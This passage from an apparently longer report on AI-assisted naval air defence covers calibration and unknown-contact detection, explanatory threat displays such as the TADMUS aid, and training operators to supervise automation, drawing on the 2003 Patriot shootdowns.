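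The number of tests grows quickly as conditions are combined. Four sea states, three levels of traffic, and jamming on or off make 24 combinations, and testing 100 tracks at a single confidence level in each would take 2,400 tracks. Nobody will test every combination, so officers need to know which ones were not tested. In the opinion piece *Military AI*, Oktenli argues that a confidence figure should always come with the conditions in which it holds, and that the system's authority to act alone should shrink automatically outside those conditions. The rule is sensible, but it works only if the software can detect when it is outside them.

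### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Changes in the ship's position or the sea state are easy to detect because the ship's instruments measure both. It is harder to detect that a contact is of a type missing from the software's training examples. One method measures how far a new input lies from those examples. Another treats low confidence as a warning that the type may be new.

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested both distance scores and low-confidence scores on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They left one type out of the training data and measured how often the software gave those ships a higher warning score than the types it knew, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For tankers in one collection of images, the best distance score was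 higher for the unfamiliar ship 88% of the time. The best score based on low confidence was higher only 43% of the time, so the software tended to be more confident about the ships it had never seen. In the other collection, the best distance score for tankers was higher about 49% of the time. A detector of unfamiliar ships that works with one radar may therefore be no better than chance with another.

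Awais and colleagues also moved models from one collection to the other with every ship type included. One model got 64.5% of the ships right only because it called nearly all of them cargo ships. It recognised no tankers or fishing vessels.

Results for sonar are similar. In *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation*, Hu, Ding and Jiang (2026) tested software meant to classify known types of ship by their sound and reject all other sounds. They used recordings of civil ships, partly with simulated sea conditions. They scored both tasks together out of 100, using a measure that is high only if the software does both well. Rejecting sounds that the software classified with low confidence scored 14, and their own method scored 57. Software that scored 57 by doing both tasks equally well would still accept 43% of unknown sounds as known types of ship.

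Disagreement between models can give another warning. Rowe (2023), in *Enhancing Trust in Battle-Management Systems That Use Artificial Intelligence*, made small changes to real ship-tracking data from US coastal waters and ran eight standard machine-learning methods on the result. Some methods became much less accurate, while others hardly changed. Rowe argues that an enemy will find it hard to fool several kinds of model with the same false data, so frequent disagreement is suspicious. Checking for disagreement is a good defence against small changes designed to mislead one model, but it would do less against a drone that convincingly copied an airliner's IFF reply, because every model would receive the same reply. The data also included few military ships, which were among the hardest types to classify.

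### Declining to answer

Software that can detect doubtful cases can leave them to the operator. Suppose the software in the invented table labels a track hostile when the stated probability is above 50%. It gets 35 of 50 labels right, or 70%. If it leaves the 20 tracks with stated probabilities of 30% or 60% unlabelled, it gets 24 of the remaining 30 right, or 80%. But the crew then has 20 more tracks to identify, and the software still labels four harmless tracks hostile with 90% confidence.

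Those confident errors are the main weakness of this remedy, and they become more common when conditions change. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that classifiers of this kind became "over-confidently wrong" in tests on artificial data and on cancer images from a different hospital system. It also found that temperature scaling improved calibration but did not help the software choose which cases to decline. Temperature scaling makes the scores more or less extreme but largely keeps their order, so mostly the same cases still score lowest.

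The software can also give a partial answer, such as "airliner or patrol aircraft". A method called conformal prediction makes the list of possible labels long enough to include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that this guarantee fails if the images or the mix of cases changes. A ship moving inshore would probably face both changes. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new setting restored the guarantee, but a newly arrived ship has no such collection.

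When the crew has time to investigate, it is still better for the software to decline to answer than to guess. In a missile attack, the software may decline to answer on many tracks at once, when the operators have the least time for extra work. The captain should decide beforehand who will handle those tracks.

### Recalibrating after an update

A software update can change what a score means even if the new version is better overall. Operators may have learned that a score of 0.8 is worth a close look, but the new version may give 0.8 to many more harmless tracks. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) proposes refitting the scores at each release so that each score always corresponds to the same false alarm rate. For example, one in every 1,000 harmless cases would always score 0.5 or higher.

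This method suits navies in one respect, because it needs only harmless examples. To estimate a false-alarm rate p to within a fraction r of its value, the number of examples needed is roughly

n ≈ 4/(r²p)

Measuring a false-alarm rate of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless tracks. A ship that sees 500 a day would need 128 days to collect them. A navy that keeps its raw sensor recordings can avoid the wait by replaying them through the new version of the system before releasing it.

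Berlin tested the method on credit-card fraud, where a target of 0.1% produced an actual rate of 0.1005% on new transactions. The method depends on harmless cases staying much the same from month to month, which may be true of card payments but not of a ship that moves from the open ocean to a fishing ground. A fixed false-alarm rate also doesn't give the probability that an alarm is right, because that depends on how many hostile tracks are around. It doesn't show how many attacks the new version misses, either. To measure that, the navy needs recordings of exercises or simulated attacks, both of which have limits.

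After the release, somebody has to check that the software stays calibrated. Franck and colleagues propose a running chart that compares each prediction with the outcome and gives a warning when the accumulated mismatch passes a limit. On a ship, the chart could use only contacts whose identity was later confirmed. Most of these would be airliners and friendly aircraft, so the chart could show no problem even if the software did badly on contacts that never identified themselves.

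Zang and colleagues' own method needs no confirmed identities. It compares the detector's current outputs with the mix of targets and empty sea in its training data, and treats a large difference as a sign of errors. On the Yantai recordings, the two versions of this method estimated the error rate to within about 2 and 4 percentage points, compared with 32 for estimates based on average confidence. On a warship, a real raid would also change the mix of tracks. If hostile tracks rose from 1% of the total to 10%, a similar monitor would report an error rate of about 9% even if the software labelled every track correctly. The crew might then doubt the software during the attack.

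Software could also adjust itself during the watch, but Hu and colleagues found that this can work badly when many sound clips in a row come from the same ship. Several self-adjusting methods classified about 72% of known ships correctly when short clips arrived in random order, but only about 42% when the clips arrived in the order of the original recordings. The same kind of software without any adjustment got 69%. A frigate that follows one vessel for hours would produce similar runs of clips, so it is safer to recalibrate the software ashore and test the result before sending it to the ship.

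That test should compare the old and new versions track by track. Two versions that each label 950 of 1,000 recorded tracks correctly can disagree on as many as 100. The crew should see examples of these disagreements before they use the new version, because their experience with the old one is most likely to mislead them on such tracks.

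## Showing operators the reasons and the doubts

An officer cannot tell from a calibrated figure such as "hostile, 80%" whether a particular track is among the 80% that are hostile or the 20% that are not. To judge that, the officer needs the display to show the evidence behind the label, and what is missing or doubtful. The US Navy built and tested such a display in the 1990s, in a research programme it started after the Vincennes shot down an airliner.

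### The TADMUS decision aid

The Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme first measured how officers performed with their existing displays. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) describes tests in which six pairs of captains and tactical action officers worked through four 25-minute scenarios in a simulated Aegis operations room. The officers took only about half of the actions that their rules of engagement required. They forgot which aircraft they had already warned, and reported that aircraft were turning away when they were still inbound. The displays showed only the current altitude, so an officer had to remember the earlier number and subtract to notice a descent, often while switching between three or four contacts a minute.

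The new aid was an extra screen beside the existing ones. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe its six modules in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*.

| Module | What it shows | What it helps with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track summary | Current position, speed and altitude, and whether the aid considers the track a threat | Reading the main values quickly |
| Track history | A graph of the track's past movement, with both sides' weapon ranges | Seeing a climb or descent at a glance |
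| Response manager | Pre-planned actions, with the earliest and latest useful moment for each | Remembering what is done and what is due |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against the label, and the assumptions behind it | Checking the label when the data conflict |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares for values that fit or do not fit a typical threat | Matching the track to a known type |
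| Track priority list and alerts | Tracks in order of priority, with the latest alert and next action | Noticing a neglected track |

The designers wanted the aid to show reasons as well as instructions. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the facts that might justify it. Hutchins and colleagues cite research by Andre and Wickens in which people understood a system's state more accurately when the display showed them the situation instead of a command. The response manager shows both, listing an action, such as jamming, next to a pointer showing that the track has come within the range where jamming would work.

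*Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System* (Rummel, 1995) describes how the evidence lists changed during the design. The draft version covered three explanations: an attack, harassment, or an aircraft in distress. For each, it listed the supporting evidence and the assumptions an officer would have to accept, but no evidence against it. "Descending" appeared under all three, so it could not help anyone choose between them. The later version added the evidence against each label and kept the assumptions, which were meant to prompt officers to look for ways to settle their doubts. For example, calling an aircraft a threat might mean assuming that it carries a weapon, which the crew could check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

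### The test with eight teams

Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, tested an earlier version of the aid with eight experienced command teams. Each team did two peacekeeping scenarios with the existing displays alone and two with the aid as well. An observer checked every minute whether the captain and TAO were looking at the aid, and on average they were looking at it in 66% of the checks.

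With the aid, teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through the scenarios, but not late, when the dangerous tracks may have been obvious. They were more likely to take defensive action in time against imminent threats. They warned roughly as many aircraft as without it, and spent less time passing each other sensor data by voice.

These are useful gains, but they don't show that the lists of reasons helped. The researchers could not test the modules separately, and the officers mostly used the track summary, track history and response manager, so a graph of altitude and a list of overdue actions could explain much of the improvement. The officers rated the evidence lists highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft, but the paper gives no count of such attacks with and without the aid. The researchers also claim lower workload in the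 abstract, but the results include no measurement of it. Fewer voice messages may mean that the officers had less to do, or only that they were reading instead of talking.

### Why the first ranking was too simple

Experienced Navy personnel found the aid's automatic threat ranking "overly simplistic", according to Liebhaber and Feher. Rummel's interviews with seven captains and nine TAOs help explain what they wanted instead. The Aegis rules at the time ranked tracks by range and closing speed, or by the last opportunity to engage them. The interviewed officers wanted the ranking to also use each track's identity and the time until it could fire its weapons, and possibly its flight profile, the region and the political situation.

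Suppose an airliner is 30 miles away and closing at 450 knots, while a hostile fighter is 60 miles away and closing at 600 knots, with a missile it can fire from 40 miles. The airliner will arrive in four minutes and the fighter in six, so a rule based on range and speed ranks the airliner first, even though the fighter can fire in two minutes.

Adding more factors would not have satisfied everyone. One officer thought automatic ranking was unrealistic because crews usually do not know the range of an aircraft's weapons and because the software's assumptions tended to be too pessimistic to be useful. Officers in the later test asked to be able to override the aid's priorities and threat assessments. If a system allows this, the display should mark each override so that the next watch does not mistake an officer's opinion for the software's calculation.

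Rummel also asked 11 of the officers how they would use the whole screen. Five said they would study the evidence first. Three would start from the system's priorities or suggested responses and then look for support. The other three would hardly use the screen, mainly because it drew attention to one track at the expense of the overall picture. The officers who start from the system's suggestion are the most at risk of the backward reasoning described earlier, so the screen should show the evidence against a label without anyone asking for it. The officers were giving opinions on draft displays, which they saw mostly as still pictures, and they might work differently on a real watch.

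### Seven guidelines for a threat display

Liebhaber and Feher combined such interviews with their own research on how personnel rate threats, and proposed seven guidelines.

| Guideline | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| When an operator selects a track, open a window near it with the threat rating, its history and the cues | Officers preferred this to the standard readout and wanted the data close to the track |
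| Show the rating graphically and as high, medium or low | Officers thought that a number implied false precision |
| Show how the rating has changed | A history makes it easier to form a coherent explanation of the track's behaviour |
| List every cue the software used, with its value | Officers can verify the rating and are less likely to rely on a few cues |
| Put the most important cues first | This matches the order in which officers expect to use them |
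| Show how much each cue raises or lowers the rating | A cue near the top of the list may have little effect on this track's rating |
| Keep a separate list of tracks in order of threat | Officers can take in the main threats at a glance |

Liebhaber and Feher cite experiments in which the order of information affected air-defence officers' judgements, so the guideline to put favourite cues first may strengthen officers' habit of relying on them. The sixth guideline should counter this, because a short bar beside a familiar cue shows that the cue matters little in the current case. Nobody knows how well this would work, since Liebhaber and Feher did not test the display with operators.

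### High, medium and low, or a probability

The evidence that officers prefer words to numbers comes from their conversations with the researchers. Liebhaber and Feher also cite research suggesting that words are easier to understand, and that graphics suit judgements such as "more threatening" or "less threatening". The main experiment they cite on graphics compared graphics with words, so it does not show that words are better than numbers. Liebhaber and Feher also suggest that graphics may lead to less risky decisions, but in an operations room it is often unclear whether firing or holding fire is less risky.

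The best argument for showing a probability is that the officer needs one to compare with the threshold for firing. Suppose "low" means any probability of hostility below 30%. In a war zone where the threshold is 10%, the word covers both a track at 5%, which the ship should not engage, and one at 25%, which it perhaps should. People may also understand the words differently. If the captain takes "high" to mean above 90% and the TAO takes it to mean above 50%, they can agree that a track is "high" while holding different beliefs about it. Numbers also let a navy check whether about 80% of the tracks rated at 80% proved hostile, which it cannot do for "high" unless somebody has defined the word.

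The officers were still right to object to a numerical threat rating, since the rating is not a probability. A display could therefore rate the overall threat as high, medium or low, and give a percentage for identity where tests have shown that the percentage is calibrated.

The percentage might be clearer as a frequency, such as "about 30 of 100 past tracks like this were hostile". Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, whose work Liebhaber and Feher cite, found that people reason better about evidence presented as frequencies. If nobody has tested the software in the ship's current conditions, showing "no tested figure here" is more useful than showing a precise percentage.

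### Trust but verify

The display should also show when the software is likely to be wrong. St. John, Manes and Osga, in *A “Trust But Verify” Design for Course of Action Displays*, point out that automation often fails in conditions that people can recognise beforehand. Operators can then check it more carefully in those conditions, instead of watching it equally closely all the time. St. John and colleagues put the conditions into three groups:

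- The quality of the data, which falls when a link is down or bad weather degrades a sensor.
- The quality of the algorithm, which may not suit a new region or type of aircraft, or may leave out something important.
- The quality of the user, which depends on skill, workload and fatigue. An exhausted operator may do better with imperfect automation than alone.

The second half of the design lets operators choose how closely to check a recommendation. The most important information stays on the screen, where even a busy operator can check it at a glance. An operator with more time or less trust can compare the factors behind the recommendation, and then open the raw data. The first check has to be very easy because an overloaded operator will probably skip the others.

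St. John and colleagues applied this to choosing an aircraft to intercept an unknown intruder. Four former Navy specialists helped them identify 14 factors, which they reduced to four for the algorithm: range, weapons, fuel and the availability of a tanker. Officers could put a "sticky note" beside an aircraft to record something the algorithm left out, such as "inexperienced pilot".

They then compared two ways of showing the options, a table and small graphs, with each placed either on the map or separate from it. The table made it easier to compare one factor, such as fuel, across several aircraft. The graphs, which bulged outwards where an aircraft did well and curved inwards where it did badly, made it easier to judge one aircraft as a whole. The table on the map did slightly better than the other arrangements.

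The researchers gave these ratings themselves and left it to later work to test whether the display would build trust or reduce complacency. The paper's careful design analysis gives good reasons to expect a benefit but does not prove one.

It also leaves open whether and how to display the user's own condition. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes a related idea for people who supervise autonomous merchant ships. The system would estimate the operator's state in real time and adjust what it explains and when. On a warship, shorter explanations would save a busy operator reading time, but the warnings about bad data should stay, because a busy operator is least likely to look for them.

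### A threat display in words

A threat-ranking display based on these principles might show the following for an invented track, 7031, which is 40 miles from the ship and flying towards it at 300 knots.

| Depth of check | What the operator sees |
| --- | --- |
| A glance, always on the screen | Unknown aircraft, 8 minutes away. Threat MEDIUM, was LOW 3 minutes ago. Main reason: descending. Warning: IFF unreliable. |
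| A few seconds, after selecting the track | For hostile: descending, no IFF reply. Against: inside an air lane, no fighter radar detected. Not known: where it took off. Assumption: it carries a weapon. Without the descent, the threat would be LOW. |
| Longer, to judge the software | IFF reset 10 minutes ago, so a missing reply counts for little. Probability of hostility: no tested figure this close to the coast. Not used in the ranking: the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air. |
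| Raw data and notes | Altitude at one-minute intervals: 9,000, 8,000, 7,000 and 6,000 feet. Last radar measurement 2 seconds ago. Source: own radar only. Note from the last watch: "Evening flight usually descends here." |

The IFF warning is in the top row because it changes the meaning of "no IFF reply" in the second. If the warning were only in the third row, an operator in a hurry would give the missing reply too much weight. The third row suggests calling the carrier as the most useful next check. The raw altitudes let anyone confirm the descent in a few seconds, and the note offers an innocent explanation that the software could not detect. The other tracks would show only their top row, so that one aircraft does not fill the screen.

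### Effects on accuracy, speed, workload and trust

A recent experiment tested explanations more directly than the TADMUS study, though not on a naval task. Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI to judge 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The software was right about 14 alerts and wrong about six. One group saw only the software's verdict. A second had a dashboard showing, for instance, which data had influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could question a chatbot that drew on the same evidence. Participants answered before using their display and again afterwards.

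| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Changed a wrong answer when the software was right | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations improved accuracy, but accepting every verdict without looking would have scored 70%. The chatbot group scored about the same, and the dashboard group only slightly higher. If every decision was simply to accept or reject the verdict, the averages imply that people accepted about 10.6 of the 14 right verdicts without an explanation and 13 with either kind. They also imply that people accepted about 4.2 of the six wrong verdicts with or without the dashboard, and 4.8 with the chatbot. Most of the gain therefore came from accepting more good advice, and people got no better at rejecting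 bad advice.

The bottom row of the table looks worse for the dashboard than these totals do. Both can be right if the dashboard led some people to abandon correct answers but helped others notice errors they had first accepted. The statistical significance reported for the last three rows also looks too strong for 57 people whose scores varied so much. A rough recalculation from the published averages and spreads, using one score per person, suggests the drop in the bottom row is probably real but the rise in the row above could be chance.

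There is less evidence on speed. The TADMUS teams recognised critical contacts earlier and more often acted against imminent threats in time, but the study did not measure how long an officer needed to read the evidence and decide. Nguyen and colleagues do not describe measuring decision time or workload either. A display that improves accuracy but takes 20 seconds longer to read could be valuable for a distant aircraft but useless against a missile.

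The chatbot and dashboard groups reported almost the same trust in the software, at 4.23 and 4.20, even though the chatbot group abandoned correct answers much more often. A navy that only asked its operators how much they trusted each display would have missed this difference. The TADMUS officers rated the usefulness of their aid, rather than their trust in it, at an average of 5.97 out of 7.

Neither experiment shows whether displaying uncertainty helps. Nguyen and colleagues made the software's confidence a poor guide to whether it was right, so that participants could not rely on it. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Tolcott and Marvin in which Army intelligence analysts showed less confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) when displays made the uncertainty about enemy positions explicit. This result supports showing doubts on a threat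 display, although intelligence analysts usually have more time than a TAO under attack.

### Explanations for wrong answers

These results support the common objection that explanations can make a wrong answer more convincing. An explanation can correctly describe how the software reached its answer even if the answer is wrong. If the radar gets an aircraft's altitude wrong, the display may accurately give "descending" as the main reason for a high threat rating while the aircraft is climbing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's fluent sentences make such an answer easier to accept without checking the data.

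Explanations can still do more good than harm. By the estimates above, the chatbot made people 17 percentage points more likely to accept a right verdict and 10 points more likely to accept a wrong one. If accepting a wrong verdict is as bad as rejecting a right one, that is an improvement whenever the software is right more than about 37% of the time. If it is 20 times as bad, as it might be for a "hostile" label in a strait full of airliners, the software has to be right more than about 92% of the time.

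Another reply is that the design of the explanation matters. The dashboard and the chatbot used the same evidence, but people with the dashboard kept more of their right answers. This is a reason to show operators values and short lists rather than a written story about what an aircraft is doing. Lists of evidence against the label, like those in the TADMUS aid, should help further, though the researchers did not test them separately.

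Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding steps that make people stop and think before they accept an answer, but did not test any. Asking for the operator's own view first is probably not enough, because participants in the study had already given one and many still abandoned it when the software was wrong. A more demanding step would require the operator to read out the raw value behind the main reason, and name the best evidence against the label, before changing a track to hostile. If this takes ten seconds, a crew has time for it with 40 seconds left but not with two, so the captain should decide beforehand which tracks require it.

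## Training operators to supervise instead of operate by hand

A warning that IFF is unreliable helps only if operators know what it means for the next track and have practised acting on it. As a combat management system takes over more work, operators spend less time building the picture by hand and more time directing the software, checking its output and stepping in when it goes wrong. Engineers call this supervisory control, and practice at working a console quickly teaches only part of it. The best documented failure to train for supervisory control occurred in the US Army's land-based Patriot missile batteries, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

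### Six skills, and what a drill leaves out

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) defined supervisory control for air defence and interviewed 29 Patriot soldiers about it. By their definition, an operator has to understand how the mission, the settings and the crew's roles fit together, set the system up to match, read its data correctly, respond, and adapt when conditions change. A trainer on a warship could test each of these skills separately.

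| Skill | A way to test it |
| --- | --- |
| Setting the system up | Ask what the system will do if someone changes a given switch or rule now |
| Predicting where it will fail | Before an exercise, have operators write down which labels they expect to go wrong, then compare |
| Spreading attention | Change something important far from the contact that everyone is watching |
| Spotting a wrong output | Give a track the wrong label while the console shows its correct height and speed |
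| Intervening in time | Measure the time from the first clue to the order |
| Continuing without it | Switch off automatic identification halfway through |

A simple console drill tests few of the skills needed to supervise. A simulated missile appears, and the operator has to make the right calls and press the right buttons within a set time. Crews need such drills, because nobody can look up a procedure with 40 seconds left. But if a drill has 20 contacts, all of them correctly labelled missiles, an operator who approves everything without looking gets full marks, and one who checks each altitude may lose some for being slow. The drill then rewards approving without checking, which is the most dangerous habit when a label is wrong.

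Trainers can easily neglect to teach operators how to divide their attention, because they expect automation to free up that attention. Brown, Folger and colleagues (2021), in *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation*, paired each of 20 mid-grade US officers with a person who played an automated assistant in a firefighting game. As the assistant became more capable, the officers handed it more tasks but did not rate their workload lower. The scenarios also got harder, which may have hidden some reduction in workload. Still, a captain should not assume that an operator with more automation has attention to spare.

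### The Patriot shootdowns

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and helped investigate the shootdowns. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two engagement modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. The designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft can be mistaken for missiles.

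Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley thinks the experience made the Army complacent. The Army then trained its operators less and used less experienced crews.

In 2003, after a battery shot down the British Tornado mentioned earlier, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director, an officer who coordinated several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

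The director needed to remember what "ready" would do in that mode. Carrying out the order faster would only have launched the missile sooner. The standby precaution had given the crew time to question the false track, and the order accidentally took that time away.

*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reports that the Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and said the system was too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. The board also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be in effect fully automated.

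Hawley described the dangers of using Patriot this way in an unpublished 1992 paper, 11 years before the two aircraft were lost, which makes his warning better evidence than an explanation made up afterwards. The laboratory's investigation, which relied on documents, interviews and watching crews train, makes a strong case that the training did not suit the job. Its case that better training would have saved both aircraft is weaker, because it did not compare crews that had trained differently.

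The overall rate of mistakes is also uncertain. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the invasion, hitting nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Two of 11 is 18%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

### What the Army changed

The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added more oversight of decisions to fire. Trainees now practise handling incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question how the system has classified a track. The designers also added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement, so launchers no longer need to be put on standby.

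The teaching changed less. Hawley's team ran a demonstration with an operational unit using deliberate practice, in which trainees work on specific weaknesses under an expert who corrects them. An Armed Forces Journal article reported positive results but gave no figures. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the teaching method, which Hawley's team thought mattered more. Soldiers also kept moving to other jobs before mastering this one. By 2017 the courses were not much longer, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not go as planned.

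These lessons need some adapting for a ship. A Patriot control station has a crew of three, two of whom work directly with the system. A warship may have 25 people on watch, so more people could notice a mistake, but a wrong report also has more people to pass through. The battery's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing, while Aegis crews can write rules for particular kinds of track, which gives them finer control but also more settings that someone could forget. A ship's captain usually holds the authority to fire, whereas the Air Force took that authority away from Patriot batteries after the second shootdown. Despite these differences, a naval operator could still make the tactical director's mistake.

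### Manual fundamentals and known limits

Researchers have tested parts of a training sequence for supervisors, mostly on students. In 2021 the US National Academies reviewed the research still needed on training people to work with AI, and placed training to calibrate people's expectations of autonomous teammates six to ten years away, or 2027 to 2031, according to a table reproduced by McCarthy and colleagues. A navy that now wants such a course has to build it from partial evidence.

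The course should start with the tasks that trainees will later have to check. They should match two ships' reports of one aircraft, work out from successive altitudes whether it is climbing, and identify it without a suggested label. Hawley and colleagues give two reasons to do this without much automation. An automated system often doesn't let a beginner progress from easy tasks to hard ones, and it may filter out the raw data from which experts learn to recognise patterns. However, they leave open whether operators must learn on less automated equipment first.

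Training then covers the system's known limits. Citing Lee and See, Hawley and colleagues recommend teaching how reliable the system is, what causes its failures, and how conditions affect them. For a naval radar, operators might learn that small surface tracks produce many false alarms in heavy rain, why this happens, and what the raw display looks like when it does. Trainers can teach this only if the navy has tested the system where it performs badly and is honest about the results.

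The Patriot soldiers ranked eight problems by how much each could harm the mission. Not understanding how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias scored only 3.0, mostly because soldiers thought their training had dealt with it. Their belief is weak evidence that the training worked, since people who accept a wrong label without noticing can't report the mistake. The warrant officers who specialised in the system worried more about automation bias than the other soldiers.

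### Practice with right and wrong advice

The best evidence for exposing trainees to failures comes from an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Twenty-three engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair.

All the students first spent up to four hours learning to find and fix faults by hand. The experimenters then warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to check it. The aid handled all ten training faults correctly for half of the students and silently missed two of the ten for the others.

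In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to react before the system reached a dangerous state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures in training. Manual practice and a general warning therefore did not make most students check. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% failed to react). The warned group had probably learned to check from the earlier miss, but on a ship the first silent failure may let a missile through.

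The training did not help students catch a wrong diagnosis. When the aid named the wrong fault at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed its advice, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with the opposite pattern, in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them search for faults the aid had missed. A naval course therefore has to include missed threats, wrong labels, wrong rankings and bad engagement proposals, because practice with one may not carry over to the others.

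About a fifth of those who followed the wrong advice had looked at all the data that proved it wrong. Trainers should therefore ask what an operator concluded from the altitude readout, not just whether the operator looked at it.

The experiment was small and included no naval personnel. It tested the students on the day they trained, so nobody knows whether the benefit would last through a deployment. The paper also does not report whether students exposed to failures became too ready to reject good advice. This is a risk because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that an aid's failures affect people's trust and checking more than its successes do. If one label in five is wrong in training but only one in 50 is wrong at sea, trainees may begin a deployment too suspicious of the system. Instructors should tell them the real error rate and include training runs without system errors.

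### Losing sensors or automation

Operators need to practise handling system failures both with and without an alarm. The Australian submarine experiments suggest that failures without an alarm are harder to handle. A trainer could switch off the identification friend or foe (IFF) display with an alarm in one run and let it fail without one in the next.

Operators also get less done when they have to continue by hand. If automatic identification stops with 34 tracks on the screen and an operator needs a minute for each, the last one will wait more than half an hour. The crew should practise choosing the five most important tracks and saying aloud which ones nobody is watching.

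A short exercise is a poor test of vigilance because everyone knows that something is about to happen. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Patriot investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Patriot operators on deployment typically monitor the system for 12 to 24 hours straight, and Drzymala and colleagues say that vigilance is hard to train outside deployment. A better test would use long simulated watches, with one fault late in some and none in others.

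Manual skills fade when operators rarely use them. Augier and Porchia, writing on CIMSEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page in November 2026, borrow three terms from medicine for what can happen when people rely on AI. "Deskilling" is losing a skill, "never-skilling" is never acquiring it, and "mis-skilling" is learning wrong behaviour from the AI. An operator who has lost a skill may need only a refresher, but one who never acquired it needs the original course. A monthly test of identifying recorded tracks by hand would help distinguish these two cases, if the operator's score at qualification is also on record.

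### Whole-team exercises and debriefs

After the Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train Aegis crews. It concluded that crews had to learn to adapt their decisions to ambiguous situations, and that ships had to train teams as well as individuals. Hawley and colleagues recommend training like airlines' crew resource management, which teaches people to draw on everyone and everything available. For an operations room, this could mean practising how to report a fault at handover, contradict a senior officer and call a halt to firing.

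Trainees learn little from a long exercise alone. In units that Hawley's team observed, they often fought through a scenario with little supervision or feedback. In a good debrief, the trainer explains why each decision was right or wrong, which requires knowing what people believed at the time. Memories change once everyone knows how the exercise ended, so the trainer should ask during the run. A quick question over the headset, such as "Is IFF working?", is enough, and the trainer can later compare each answer with the recording.

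The debrief should also cover near misses. Hawley and colleagues point to nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks as places where crews treat a small lapse as a sign of something worse. In an operations room, resetting a faulty IFF system and carrying on would count as a lapse even if nobody fired.

### A scenario with planted faults

In this invented exercise, a destroyer escorts a carrier near a hostile coast while the carrier's jets return from a strike. The exercise lasts 40 minutes, and each event is worth two points.

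| Minute | What the crew sees | What is true | What earns the points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Friendly labels stop appearing on new tracks, with no alarm | The ship's IFF has failed | Someone tests it on the ship's own helicopter and tells the TAO by minute 10 |
| 14 | After three false alarms over the coast, the system proposes engaging a fourth contact there | It is a missile | The TAO approves within 40 seconds |
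| 22 | The system proposes engaging an unknown aircraft descending towards the carrier at 300 knots | It is a returning jet | The TAO holds fire and asks the carrier |
| 30 | The data link fails, with an alarm | Other ships' tracks are going out of date | The watch marks those tracks and checks the important ones by voice |
| 33 | Automatic identification stops with 12 tracks on the screen | The crew has to identify them by hand | Operators start with the four most urgent and get at least three right |

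A crew that approves every proposal will shoot down the jet at minute 22, and one that refuses every proposal will let the missile through at minute 14. Either crew can still score eight out of ten if it does everything else perfectly, so the trainer should fail any crew that gets either decision wrong, whatever its total.

A crew that finds the IFF fault by minute 10 has good reason to doubt that a missing reply at minute 22 means much. If a crew misses the fault but still holds fire, it may have been lucky.

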